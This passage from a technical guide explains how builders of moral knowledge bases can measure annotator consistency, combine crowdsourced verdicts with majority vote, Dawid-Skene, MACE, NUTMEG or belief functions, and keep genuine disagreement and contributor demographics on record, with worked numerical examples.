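Repeating only the most disputed items can exaggerate how much agreement improves in a second round. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, including some on which they had strongly disagreed. They agreed much more the second time, and the scores changed most on the texts where they had first disagreed most. Some of this may be real improvement, but extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second attempt anyway.

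People may answer from memory if a question is repeated in the same session. Two weeks is a reasonable gap, and Abercrombie and colleagues used it in *Consistency is Key* after reviewing earlier work. If the sessions are closer together, the builder can reorder the options, or change the characters' names as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did. Too much repetition may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. In an experiment with 607 people, Pillai and co-authors showed that seeing the same report of wrongdoing repeatedly can affect moral judgements.

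Asking each person the same question three to five times is enough for most purposes. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the most frequent of three answers has a 94.7% chance of being the usual one, and the most frequent of five has a 97.8% chance. Asking twice, and a third time only if the first two answers differ, gives the same result as always asking three times, because a third answer can't outvote two that agree. For the same person, this takes about 2.2 questions on average. It finds the usual answer but doesn't show how stable that answer is, because someone picking at random between two options would give the same answer twice half the time.

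### When to store an entry as uncertain

Unstable answers to hard cases are weak evidence about the person who gave them. Suppose a project asks each contributor about three easy cases and three hard ones, five times each, which gives 15 answers for each kind. If ordinary contributors give their usual answer to hard cases 86% of the time, a rule that dropped anyone who departed from it three or more times would remove about 35% of them. On the easy cases, with 99% stability, only about one ordinary contributor in 2,400 would depart that often, so three departures there are a good reason to check the person's other work.

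Dropping annotators would also have achieved little in Abercrombie and colleagues' four-task trial, where everyone's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%. When a contributor is steady on easy cases but wavers on a hard one, the builder should keep the person and mark the entry as uncertain. An entry such as "acceptable, 3 of 5 answers", with the dates, preserves more information than the verdict alone. A strict cut-off is unnecessary and would be unreliable with so few answers, because someone answering by coin toss would give the same answer at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases. Offering "too close to call" as an option would let indifferent contributors say so directly.

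Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that stability can also help explain why people disagree. If each person gives the same answer when a question is repeated, the disagreement probably reflects different views. If everyone's answers change, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. This is plausible, but their own test didn't confirm it. Experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels had no clear relation to the measured agreement.

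Builders who use existing collections usually can't go back to the original contributors, as Delphi's developers found. They can still ask new contributors to judge a sample of the old items twice. This can identify the kinds of cases on which one person's single answer deserves little weight, though it won't show whether the original annotator was sure.

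## Estimating reliability and combining the answers

Most moral knowledge bases store a single verdict for each item, so builders who have asked several people must combine their answers into one entry. The simplest method is majority vote, which gives everyone the same weight and uses the most common answer. It works well if the question has one right answer, each contributor is more likely than not to give it, and people make their mistakes independently.

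Under those conditions, a small group does much better than an individual. If each contributor is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority vote of five 94.2%. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three voters and 31.7% with five. Extra voters also add nothing if they copy the first person's answer, so five such voters would be right 80% of the time, the same as one. This may weaken the verdicts in Scruples, where voters can read each other's comments.

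Careless workers can also decide a majority vote. Hovy et al. (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that people who want to finish quickly often choose the same option every time, usually the first. When several of them label the same item, they can outvote the contributors who read it.

### Weighting answers by accuracy

A builder who knows how accurate each contributor is can do better than a simple count. Suppose someone who is right 90% of the time says an act is wrong, and two people who are right 60% of the time say it's acceptable. For each person, the builder compares how likely that answer would be if the act were wrong with how likely it would be if the act were acceptable. If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, multiplying the three ratios gives the odds that the act is wrong:

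odds for "wrong" = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the weighted result overturns the majority. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which a contributor of accuracy *p* has the reliability weight

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A reliability weight sets how much one contributor's answer counts. It is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for an accuracy of 0.6, so it would take six of the less accurate contributors to outvote the more accurate one. A contributor who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

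The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one act in ten in the collection is wrong, the odds that an act is wrong start at 1 to 9, and the same three answers raise them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The entry would then be "acceptable".

Weighting helps most when contributors differ in quality. In simulations, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that a simple majority vote was close to the best possible result when all the judges were good and similar, and that weights gave a worthwhile improvement when their quality varied. But weighting requires an estimate of each contributor's accuracy, and most moral items have no answer key to measure it against.

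### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

This problem arose in medicine long before crowdsourcing. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in patient records that cannot be checked against a known true answer. Its method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together, using only the observers' answers.

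The model assumes that every item *i* has a hidden true label *z*, and that each possible label *c* has some overall frequency *p(c)*. Each contributor *k* has an error table, whose entries are

πₖ(j, c) = probability that contributor k answers j when the true label is c

A hypothetical strict contributor might have this table:

| True label | Answers "wrong" | Answers "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
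| Wrong | 95% | 5% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 60% |

When this person answers "wrong", it multiplies the odds for "wrong" by only 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, whereas their answer of "acceptable" multiplies the odds for "acceptable" by 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and uses it to make a first estimate of the error tables. It then alternates between two steps. The expectation step holds the error tables fixed and calculates how probable each label is for each item:

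P(zᵢ = c) ∝ p(c) × product over contributors of πₖ(k's answer to item i, c)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that the probabilities for each item add up to 1. This formula assumes that contributors' answers are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and estimates the error tables again:

πₖ(j, c) = total P(zᵢ = c) over items where k answered j ÷ total P(zᵢ = c) over all items k answered

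It also updates *p(c)* to the average probability of label *c*. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cara judge ten cases. All three agree on four, Cara alone dissents on another four, and Ana and Ben each dissent alone on one. To simplify the arithmetic, each person has a single accuracy instead of a full table, and the two labels are equally likely beforehand. Measured against the majority votes, Ana and Ben start at 90% accuracy and Cara at 60%.

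| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 90% | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.7% |
| Cara | 60% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 50% |

Cara agreed with the majority on six cases out of ten, but ends with a weight of zero. On the case where Ana alone dissented, Cara's vote no longer supports Ben's, so Ana and Ben are evenly split. This is the right outcome if Cara was clicking at random. But if she read every case and has a different moral outlook from the other two, the method has discarded her opinion. The method can't distinguish these possibilities because her answers are the same in both.

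The answers alone also cannot establish which verdict is true. Swapping "wrong" and "acceptable" in all the hidden labels, and replacing each accuracy with its complement (so 90% becomes 10%), would leave the model's fit to the data unchanged. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry in a related family of models and deals with it by choosing a suitable starting point. Starting from the majority votes favours the version in which most people are usually right. The method therefore still relies on the majority votes, though it can overrule them on particular items.

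### Modelling who is guessing

Hovy and colleagues' method, called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), has a simpler account of error. It assumes that a contributor who tries always gives the true label, and that a contributor who doesn't try picks an answer from a personal habit unrelated to the case. If θ is the probability that someone is trying, and *h(a)* is how often they choose answer *a* when they aren't, then

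P(answer is a, when the true label is t) = θ × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × h(a)

Suppose someone tries half the time and otherwise always clicks "acceptable". They answer "wrong" only when they try, so under this model a single "wrong" answer establishes that the true label is "wrong". An "acceptable" answer is weaker evidence, because they are only twice as likely to give it when the true label is "acceptable" as when it is "wrong". MACE learns θ and the habits by the same kind of alternating estimation that Dawid and Skene used.

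With five possible verdicts, as in Scruples, MACE estimates five free numbers for each contributor, while a full error table has 20. Many contributors label only a few dozen items, which isn't enough to estimate 20 numbers well.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. MACE got 93% of items right in the first task and 94% in the second, compared with 90% and 93% for majority vote. Both methods got 99% right in the third, where nearly all annotators were accurate anyway. MACE was also better at identifying good annotators. The best version's estimates correlated with annotators' true accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a score based on how often each annotator agreed with the others.

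MACE can also withhold an answer when the answer is uncertain. Leaving out the least certain tenth of items raised its accuracy from 93% to 95% on the first task and from 94% to 97% on the second. In a moral knowledge base, however, the least certain items are likely to include the most contested ones, so a builder should mark them as uncertain instead of deleting them.

Hovy and colleagues also explain the problem with removing the annotators who agree least with the rest. Removing the most extreme outlier always raises the measured agreement, even if that person's work is good, so there is no natural place to stop until only one annotator remains. MACE instead keeps all the annotators and gives some more influence than others.

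### How much weighting improves ordinary labels

In November 2026, Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and several other methods on six datasets with known answers, covering pictures, music and text. They also tested item response models, which come from the study of school examinations. In the simplest one, the probability of a right answer depends on the contributor's ability minus the item's difficulty:

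P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Item response models gave the best estimates on four of the six datasets, but the margins over the next-best method were small. Dawid and Skene's model did well on photographs of animals that look alike, because it uses a table of each person's typical confusions. On one set of everyday photographs with about 51 labels each, majority vote was right 99.2% of the time, so other methods could improve on it very little.

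Some researchers prefer a simple majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which it did better than more complex models for groups of 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. The complex models can treat chance patterns as differences in skill. A builder with a careful crowd and many answers per item therefore loses little by counting votes. Weighting the answers is more useful when there are few per item and some contributors are much worse than others.

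None of these comparisons used moral data. Item response models assume that even a divisive item has one right answer, which limits how well they suit such data. They lower an annotator's estimated ability less for departing from the consensus on a "difficult" item than on an easy one, but Wullschleger and colleagues themselves warn that the scores could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views.

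### Sincere dissenters

If a contributor agrees with the consensus on 40% of the items in a collection, a method that treats the consensus as the truth will estimate their accuracy at 0.4 and give them a weight of ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or −0.41. When this contributor says an act is wrong, the method lowers the odds that it is wrong by a third.

Adding people who share the opinion makes this worse. If ten such contributors all say an act is wrong and nobody else answers, the odds that it is wrong fall from even to (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹⁰, a probability of about 1.7%. The knowledge base would then list the act as acceptable with high confidence, although all ten called it wrong.

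A negative weight makes sense when a worker has mixed up the two buttons, because reversing their answers recovers what they meant. But a vegetarian who keeps marking meat dishes as wrong means those answers, and a negative weight would still reverse them. A builder can prevent this by raising negative weights to zero. MACE prevents it automatically, because its formula never makes an answer more likely when it is false than when it is true. Ignoring the vegetarian's opinion is better than reversing it, but the entry still omits it.

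The estimates can also reinforce themselves. A dissenter's low weight makes the consensus look stronger, which further lowers the dissenter's estimated accuracy, as happened to Cara. When the builder invites back only contributors with high scores, the next batch of entries will contain even less dissent.

### Tests on subjective labels

Few researchers have tested these methods on questions where honest people disagree, because the tests need data in which somebody has already identified the careless workers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and could use only two. In one, 123 people judged the safety of 350 items of potentially harmful language, and the dataset's makers classed 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork, and 40 of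 the workers counted as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with MACE, a simple measure of agreement, and CrowdTruth, which makes some allowance for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time, and checked how many were spammers. Removing nobody would correctly classify 85% of the annotators in the safety data and 81% in the survey. On the safety data, MACE and the agreement measure exceeded that accuracy when they removed less than a tenth of the annotators, and did best at about 2–4%. On the survey, no method was more accurate than removing nobody.

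Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average answers drifted away from those of the genuine contributors. The filters usually reduced the variety of opinion as well, and CrowdTruth reduced it fastest.

The filters worked poorly because most spammers gave answers that resembled everyone else's, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat a fixed answer instead of answering at random. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with the others more often than a sincere person with unusual views, so a filter based on agreement removes the sincere person first. MACE caught every simulated spammer of this kind in the safety data, but on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, it did worse than removing nobody.

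These results depend on the dataset makers' decisions about who was a spammer, some of which may be wrong. The results are still the most relevant evidence for a moral knowledge base, since safety judgements are close to moral ones. They suggest removing only the few lowest scorers based on their answers, and relying on test questions and time records for the rest, as Fleisig and colleagues also recommend.

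*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and assigned five annotators to each of 500 items. On some items, the two groups held opposite opinions. A majority vote on such an item returns the minority's answer only when at least three of the five annotators belong to the minority, which happens about 6% of the time. Dawid and Skene's model and MACE also lost more of the minority's answers as these items became more common.

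Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. In a simulation, it recovered most of the minority's answers with little loss for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, against 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favored NUTMEG because it followed the same assumptions, but models trained on NUTMEG's output also did better with real data.

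The method requires the builder to know which group each contributor belongs to. It also assumes that everyone in a group shares one opinion on each item, which may be untrue of any real group. With five annotators per item, about a third of items would have no minority annotator, so the builder would have to guess the minority's opinion on them from other items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, which avoids asking for personal details. Models that learned from these groups predicted labels better than models trained on majority votes or on each annotator separately.

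No calculation can separate error from disagreement if there are too few answers per item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post. A two-to-one split could mean that one annotator misread the post, or that they draw the line between hateful and offensive differently from the other two. Models trained on the majority labels were overconfident about posts near that line.

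### Questions that have an answer

Methods that estimate a hidden true label suit questions that have a factual answer. For example, someone building a knowledge base of a town's norms can ask contributors what most people there would say. A contributor who often gets this wrong is a poor source on the town, whatever their own morals, and one who disagrees with the majority can still answer correctly.

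If contributors report their own opinions, a sincere answer can't be an error, and the weight should express how likely the answer is to be genuine. Suppose the figures of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 from the first example are the chances that the three people answered attentively and sincerely. The weighted share who think the act is wrong is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) ≈ 43%

The same figures gave an 80% probability of "wrong" when they represented accuracy. Three people are far too few to estimate public opinion, but the example shows that a builder has to decide what a reliability score measures before using it in a formula. Neither calculation is enough if the entries must be defensible.

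### Combining testimony with belief functions

Olson and Forbus's theory of norm learning also uses reliability to mean sincerity. In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions*, an act has exactly one of three statuses for a group: required, optional or forbidden. People's statements often leave more than one status possible. When Mary says the Flarps don't have to wear shoes in public, she rules out "required", but wearing shoes could still be optional or forbidden.

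Belief functions handle this by assigning support to sets of answers. Mary's reliability is 0.9, so the learner gives 0.9 to the set {optional, forbidden} and leaves 0.1 unassigned. The 0.1 doesn't count in favour of "required", because the chance that Mary is unreliable isn't evidence for the opposite of what she said. Demarcus, the barista who demanded shoes, has a reliability of 0.3, so the learner gives 0.3 to "required" and leaves 0.7 unassigned.

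To combine Mary's and Demarcus's support, Dempster's rule multiplies each part of hers by each part of Demarcus's and assigns each product to the answers those two parts have in common.

| | Mary: not required (0.9) | Mary: unassigned (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: required (0.3) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Required: 0.03 |
| Demarcus: unassigned (0.7) | Not required: 0.63 | Unassigned: 0.07 |

The 0.27 is the conflict, the share of support that would require both speakers to be right even though they contradict each other. The rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, so the total is 1 again. This leaves 0.863 for "not required", 0.041 for "required" and 0.096 unassigned.

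To act on a norm, the learner needs a definite answer. The theory defines the *belief* in an answer as the support that definitely favours it, and its *plausibility* as all the support compatible with it. For "not required", the belief is 0.863 and the plausibility is 0.863 + 0.096 = 0.959. The learner accepts an answer if the average of the two is at least 0.9. Here the average is 0.911, so the learner concludes that the Flarps don't require shoes. It can't conclude that shoes are optional, since the belief in "optional" alone is zero and the average is 0.479.

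The threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and a lower one would let the learner accept conclusions on weaker evidence. The result is also sensitive to the reliabilities. If Demarcus's reliability were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average would be 0.891 and the learner would reach no conclusion.

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) uses belief functions instead of ordinary probability because a Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for each possible belief of the Flarps, and a visitor has no basis for one. The usual solution is to spread the probability evenly over the possibilities, but this treats ignorance as if it were evidence. With belief functions, a learner who knows nothing leaves all the support unassigned. A Bayesian could reply that starting probabilities are at least open to inspection and that evidence gradually corrects them, while belief functions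 still require reliability figures that nobody has measured. The clearest advantage of belief functions for a moral knowledge base is that they can store a vague statement without forcing it into a precise category.

### The axioms for combining moral testimony

Olson and Forbus set out five axioms, or basic requirements, for any rule that combines two pieces of moral testimony. Dempster's rule meets three of them.

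| Axiom | What it requires | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive pooling | Support goes to what the statements have in common | Meets it |
| Commutativity | The order of the statements makes no difference | Meets it |
| Associativity | Combining the statements in different groupings makes no difference | Meets it |
| Idempotence | Combining a statement with itself changes nothing | Fails |
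| No dictator | Each speaker's claim keeps some support | Fails |

Commutativity and associativity let a builder add contributions as they arrive and get the same result as combining them all at once. Idempotence matters because datasets often contain duplicates. Under Dempster's rule, combining Mary's statement with a copy of itself would raise the support for "not required" from 0.9 to 0.99. To repair the rule, the learner records the statements behind each result. If one result includes all the testimony in another, the learner keeps the fuller one instead of combining them. If the two share only part of their testimony, the repaired rule gives no result, so a builder should label every contribution and combine each one only once.

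One person can still add weight to a claim by repeating it on several occasions, because each occasion counts as new testimony. Olson and Forbus suggest using only each speaker's most recent statement, though someone with many accounts could still contribute many statements.

A speaker becomes a dictator when the learner is completely certain of them. If Mary's reliability were 1, she would leave nothing unassigned, all of Demarcus's support would contradict hers, and the rule would discard it. Olson and Forbus therefore make the learner keep a little doubt about every speaker. With a doubt of 0.1, Mary's reliability of 1 becomes 0.9, and the result is the same as in the original example, with 0.041 for Demarcus's claim.

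Doubt also prevents some absurd results. Suppose one speaker gives 0.99 to "required" and 0.01 to "optional", while another gives 0.99 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional". "Optional" is the only answer they have in common, so Dempster's rule gives it a support of 1, although both speakers think it very unlikely. With a doubt of 0.1 about each speaker, "required" and "forbidden" get about 0.47 each and "optional" only 0.01.

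A sixth axiom, consistency, requires that the learner never accept two contradictory norms for the same group. Any acceptance threshold above 0.5 guarantees this. The average of belief and plausibility exceeds 0.5 only if an answer has more support than everything that contradicts it, which can't be true of two contradictory answers at once.

The no-dictator axiom does very little to protect minorities. If a second speaker as reliable as Mary agreed with her, the support for Demarcus's claim would drop from 0.041 to 0.004. Now suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people say an act is forbidden and 40 say it's optional, each with a reliability of 0.5. Dempster's rule gives "forbidden" about a million times as much support as "optional" (2²⁰, one doubling for each of the 20 extra speakers), and the learner accepts that the group forbids the act. This follows from the theory's assumption that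 a belief of one member is a belief of the group. A builder should store the spread of answers for a population that may be divided, and use belief functions for questions such as what one family or workplace expects.

### Where the first reliability figures come from

All of these calculations need a starting assumption about whom to trust. Dawid and Skene's method and MACE base it on agreement among contributors, which works badly when people sincerely disagree. Olson and Forbus's theory bases it on the listener's own experience of telling the truth, which a machine lacks. Olson calls this a "cold start" problem. He suggests that giving machines needs and desires similar to ours from the start might help, but regards the question as open.

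To fill the gap, a builder could ask one group of contributors a question anonymously, ask a similar group the same question in front of an employer, and use the difference to estimate how much pressure distorts the answers. The builder can also repeat the calculation with several plausible reliability values. If a small change reverses the verdict, as the change from 0.3 to 0.4 did for the Flarps' shoes, the builder should collect more answers before storing the entry as settled.

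## Keeping real disagreement and correcting for who contributed

Collecting more answers won't settle an entry if the contributors sincerely disagree. The builder then has to record the disagreement in a useful form and check whether the people who answered resemble the population that the entry describes. Agreement among contributors, the usual measure of quality in crowdsourced data, helps little with either task.

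### What low agreement can mean

*Beyond Majority Voting* gives three reasons annotators disagree. The task may be badly designed or the annotators careless, the text may be ambiguous, or the annotators may have different outlooks. A low agreement score doesn't show which one caused the disagreement.

Suppose 100 careful and sincere people judge 50 acts, and every act splits them 60 to 40. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, would be about zero, the same as if they had all answered by tossing coins. Alpha compares how often people disagree about the same act with how often they would disagree if all the answers were shuffled among the acts, and here the two rates are about equal.

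NormBank's two answers about Cambodian New Year disagree completely, but the one from the annotator who apparently knew the custom is correct and better informed than what most American workers could have supplied. Ziems and colleagues concluded that agreement was a poor measure of quality for their data and asked outside evaluators to rate the entries instead. They also surveyed every annotator on political leaning and moral outlook, and published the results with the dataset to help explain disagreements. Neither survey would show who knows about Cambodian holidays, so a short note from each contributor on how they know the custom would be more useful here.

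High agreement isn't good evidence of quality either. On the 400 Social Chemistry rules that Galarnyk and colleagues used, agreement (alpha) was −0.032 among the human annotators. Among the 11 language models it was between 0.109 and 0.155, depending on prompt wording, so a builder who chose contributors by agreement would prefer the models to the people.

### Filters that raise agreement

Many projects remove contributors or items with low agreement and then report the higher agreement that results. In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate computer-generated pictures of someone wearing a garment as "natural", "slightly unnatural, but acceptable" or "unnatural". Each questionnaire had 50 tasks, including five test questions with an obvious answer.

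The researchers removed annotators who failed the test questions, gave the same answer on more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This cut the data from 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. They then discarded every questionnaire with an alpha of 0.4 or less, which left 431,800 annotations. Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

Some of that rise was guaranteed, because discarding the questionnaires with the lowest agreement raises the average whatever the quality of the answers. Removing people who disagree with the majority has a similar effect. Suppose 100 people carefully judge 20 meals containing meat, and 70 find all of them acceptable while 30 find all of them wrong. Two people picked at random agree about 58% of the time. If the builder removes everyone who disagrees with the majority on more than 60% of the meals, all 30 objectors go. Agreement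 rises to 100%, but the remaining data describe the group less accurately than before.

The remaining raters do agree more about the remaining pictures, which is useful for training a model to predict a typical rating. The test questions are independent evidence that some of the people removed were careless. Consensus is also a reasonable target for these pictures, since most people can see that a sleeve is garbled. But Hirakawa and colleagues give only a combined total of 668,732 annotations eliminated by the three rules for removing annotators. Readers therefore can't tell from the higher agreement how many of those annotations came from careless people and how many from careful people with unusual taste.

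*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) explains that agreement after filtering describes only the subset that remains and is not a corrected value for the original task. In its data, filtering raised the match between two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical labels, but the paper does not treat 0.49 as the true level of agreement.

The same rules would do more harm to moral data. With three options, someone clicking at random disagrees with the majority about two-thirds of the time, so the 60% rule would remove about 80% of random clickers over 50 tasks. If the only options are "wrong" and "acceptable", a random clicker disagrees about half the time, and the rule would remove only about 6% of them. It would also remove about 92% of sincere contributors who disagree with the majority on 70% of such questions.

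How the builder groups the cases also affects what these rules remove. A vegan might pass the 60% rule in a batch of questions on many subjects and fail it in a batch about food. The rule for questionnaires would delete whole batches on divisive subjects such as abortion. It would also delete the 400 Social Chemistry rules if they formed one questionnaire, because their alpha of −0.032 is far too low.

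Hirakawa and colleagues' filters discarded 62% of the annotations. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, the average answers had begun to drift away from those of genuine contributors by the time filters had removed about 5% of annotators. They also asked the makers of other datasets for their unfiltered data and found that the removed answers were often lost. A builder should keep removed answers in a separate file, with the reason for each removal, so that others can check whether the filter removed dissenters.

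### Storing the spread of answers

A dataset can store how many people gave each answer instead of forcing agreement. Scruples does this for its Reddit anecdotes, so a model can learn both the most common verdict on a case and whether the community is divided on it.

Lourie and colleagues tested whether the extra information helps. They scored a model's predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted shares are closer to the actual ones:

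cross-entropy = −(sum over verdicts of actual share × ln(predicted share))

A model that gives each of the five verdicts a 20% share scores 1.609, where lower is better. Lourie and colleagues estimated that an oracle that knew the community's exact shares would score 0.735, the best possible result. Training a language model on the shares instead of the majority verdicts improved its score from 1.043 to 1.027, which closed only about 5% of the gap to the oracle's score. In another part of Scruples, where paid workers chose the less ethical of two actions, training on the shares closed about 10% of the gap. Storing the shares therefore helped, but the models' main difficulty was probably understanding the stories.

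Treating each vote as a separate training example gave a slightly worse score on the anecdotes, 1.045. Some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others, so a few popular posts had too much influence. It's better to give every case the same total influence, however many people voted on it.

A predicted share of 50% can also mean two things: that the community will probably split evenly, or that it will be nearly unanimous but which side will win is unclear. Lourie and colleagues changed the model's final layer so that it outputs a range of possible shares. The range is narrow when an even split is likely and wide when the prediction is uncertain. This version did as well as the one trained on shares.

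Entries should contain vote counts as well as percentages. A typical Scruples anecdote has eight voters. If they split five to three, the true share for the more popular verdict could plausibly be from about a quarter to nine-tenths. Entries should also record "unclear" as a separate answer. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* points out that "unclear" means the annotator couldn't make the judgement, which is different from answering no or leaving the question blank.

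The spread of judgments in a dataset reflects only the people who passed earlier filters. Before workers could compare actions for Scruples, Lourie and colleagues vetted them with MACE, which relies on agreement between workers. The disagreement they recorded may therefore be smaller than the real disagreement.

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, object more broadly that if 70% of annotators think an act is right and 30% think it's wrong, that doesn't determine what a machine should do. This is true, but a single verdict of "right" doesn't justify acting either, and it hides the disagreement. A system that has the percentages can at least present both views or ask its user before acting.

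### Separate entries for settings and groups

Some disagreements disappear when the entry describes the scene in more detail. In NormBank, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from a dentist or a patient who is checking in, but not from a patient rinsing their mouth in the chair. Delphi classified asking people about their sex life as inappropriate, but a NormBank entry marks it as acceptable for a doctor at a routine check-up.

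A model trained on NormBank correctly labelled about 75% of new combinations as expected, okay or unexpected. Training on NormBank first also raised a model's accuracy from 64.3% to 71.1% at comparing pairs of actions from Scruples. However, training first on SocialIQa, a general set of questions about social situations, raised it to 70.9%, so NormBank's detailed settings may explain little of the gain. On the longer Scruples anecdotes, training on NormBank first improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

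When groups disagree about the same scene, a builder can use NUTMEG to estimate each group's answers and store a separate entry for each group. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, accuracy on the minority's answers fell by only about 4% on average as the rate of careless answers rose from zero to 25%. But when real disagreement was rare, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed. If it reports only a few differences between two groups that otherwise agree, the builder should collect more answers before storing separate entries.

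NUTMEG can also fill in an answer for a group that never judged an item. Suppose the majority says an act is acceptable and no one from the minority has judged it. The method finds other items that the majority called acceptable and averages the minority's estimated answers to those. The result is a guess based on unrelated questions. Ivey and colleagues left this step out when they tested the method on real data, to avoid adding errors. A moral knowledge base should also leave the entry blank, because users might mistake the guess for the group's actual judgment.

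Members of a group need to check the entries that describe them. Ziems and colleagues encourage anyone who uses NormBank to let the people affected by a norm control how it is audited. This is practical because the norms that mention characteristics such as religion, age or country are labeled and easy to find, and they make up only 24% of the collection.

### Models that predict chosen groups of raters

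A builder can also train a model on individual answers and information about who gave them. A user can then ask what a particular group would probably say, for example how older people would judge a decision about elder care.

*Beyond Majority Voting* tested three designs for keeping disagreement between annotators, using several languages, including some with little training data. The first combines separate models, the second uses one model to predict several labels at once, and the third shares most of one model but gives each group its own output. Grouping annotators by agreement gave better predictions than majority votes, but these groups can be hard to interpret because people may agree for different reasons. For example, a user who wants to know what older people think needs groups based on age.

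Models trained on NUTMEG's output make better predictions, which suggests cleaning the data within each group before training. But even a good prediction of a group's answer doesn't replace asking its members about an important case.

Using an ordinary language model instead would still favor some groups over others. When Galarnyk and colleagues prompted 11 models without naming a group, nine were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and all 11 were closest to those who had never married and to those without children. Eight were closest to annotators earning $75,000 to $100,000, but this result is less certain than those for age and family because only 15 of the 100 annotators were in that income band.

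Builders can choose between these approaches after collecting the data if they store each answer with an anonymous contributor number, the setting and any group information the contributor agreed to share. They can then calculate a spread, make separate entries or train a model, none of which is possible if they keep only the majority verdict.

### Who supplied the best-known datasets

The contributors to the best-known moral datasets do not represent the population of any country. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) found that all five sources of Commonsense Norm Bank took at least some of their text from Reddit. The forum r/AmItheAsshole supplied all or a substantial part of the material for Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 (which also used other sources) and Moral Stories. These three datasets provide about 97% of Norm Bank's examples.

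Reddit users, who are younger and more often male than the general population, chose the situations these entries cover. Paid workers then judged most of those situations. Where Talat and colleagues could find information about these workers, the workers were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States.

The public Social Chemistry dataset leaves out the annotators' demographic details, so Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask its creators for them. Of the 100 people who labelled the 400 rules, all lived in the United States, 83 were white, 62 had a bachelor's degree and only 11 were aged 50 or over. Two gave their race as Black alone and two as Asian alone. Each rule had labels from 50 of the 100, so if annotators were assigned at random, about a quarter of the rules would have had no label from either of the two Black annotators.

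Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality to look for the effect of such a crowd. In its answers, personal autonomy ranked above community and religion, and care and fairness ranked above loyalty, authority and purity. The answers supported counting everyone's welfare equally, but not harming one person for the greater good. Surveys link much of this pattern to young, liberal and highly educated people in Western countries. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi reflects the views of the groups that supplied most of its annotations.

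This is plausible, though the evidence is indirect. Fraser and colleagues did not know the annotators' politics and relied on earlier research showing that Mechanical Turk workers lean liberal. Delphi's developers had also updated the system to prevent racist and sexist outputs, which may have affected some answers. The match was also imperfect, because Delphi condemned all five examples of acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. People who base their morality on autonomy tend not to condemn such acts.

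Fraser and colleagues suggest that averaging the annotations into a single label removed minority views. This can't be the whole explanation, because most Social Chemistry rules had only one annotator, leaving nothing to average. A model trained on many single judgements can still learn the most common outlook among the annotators. Keeping every answer would therefore not have been enough, since few annotators had other outlooks.

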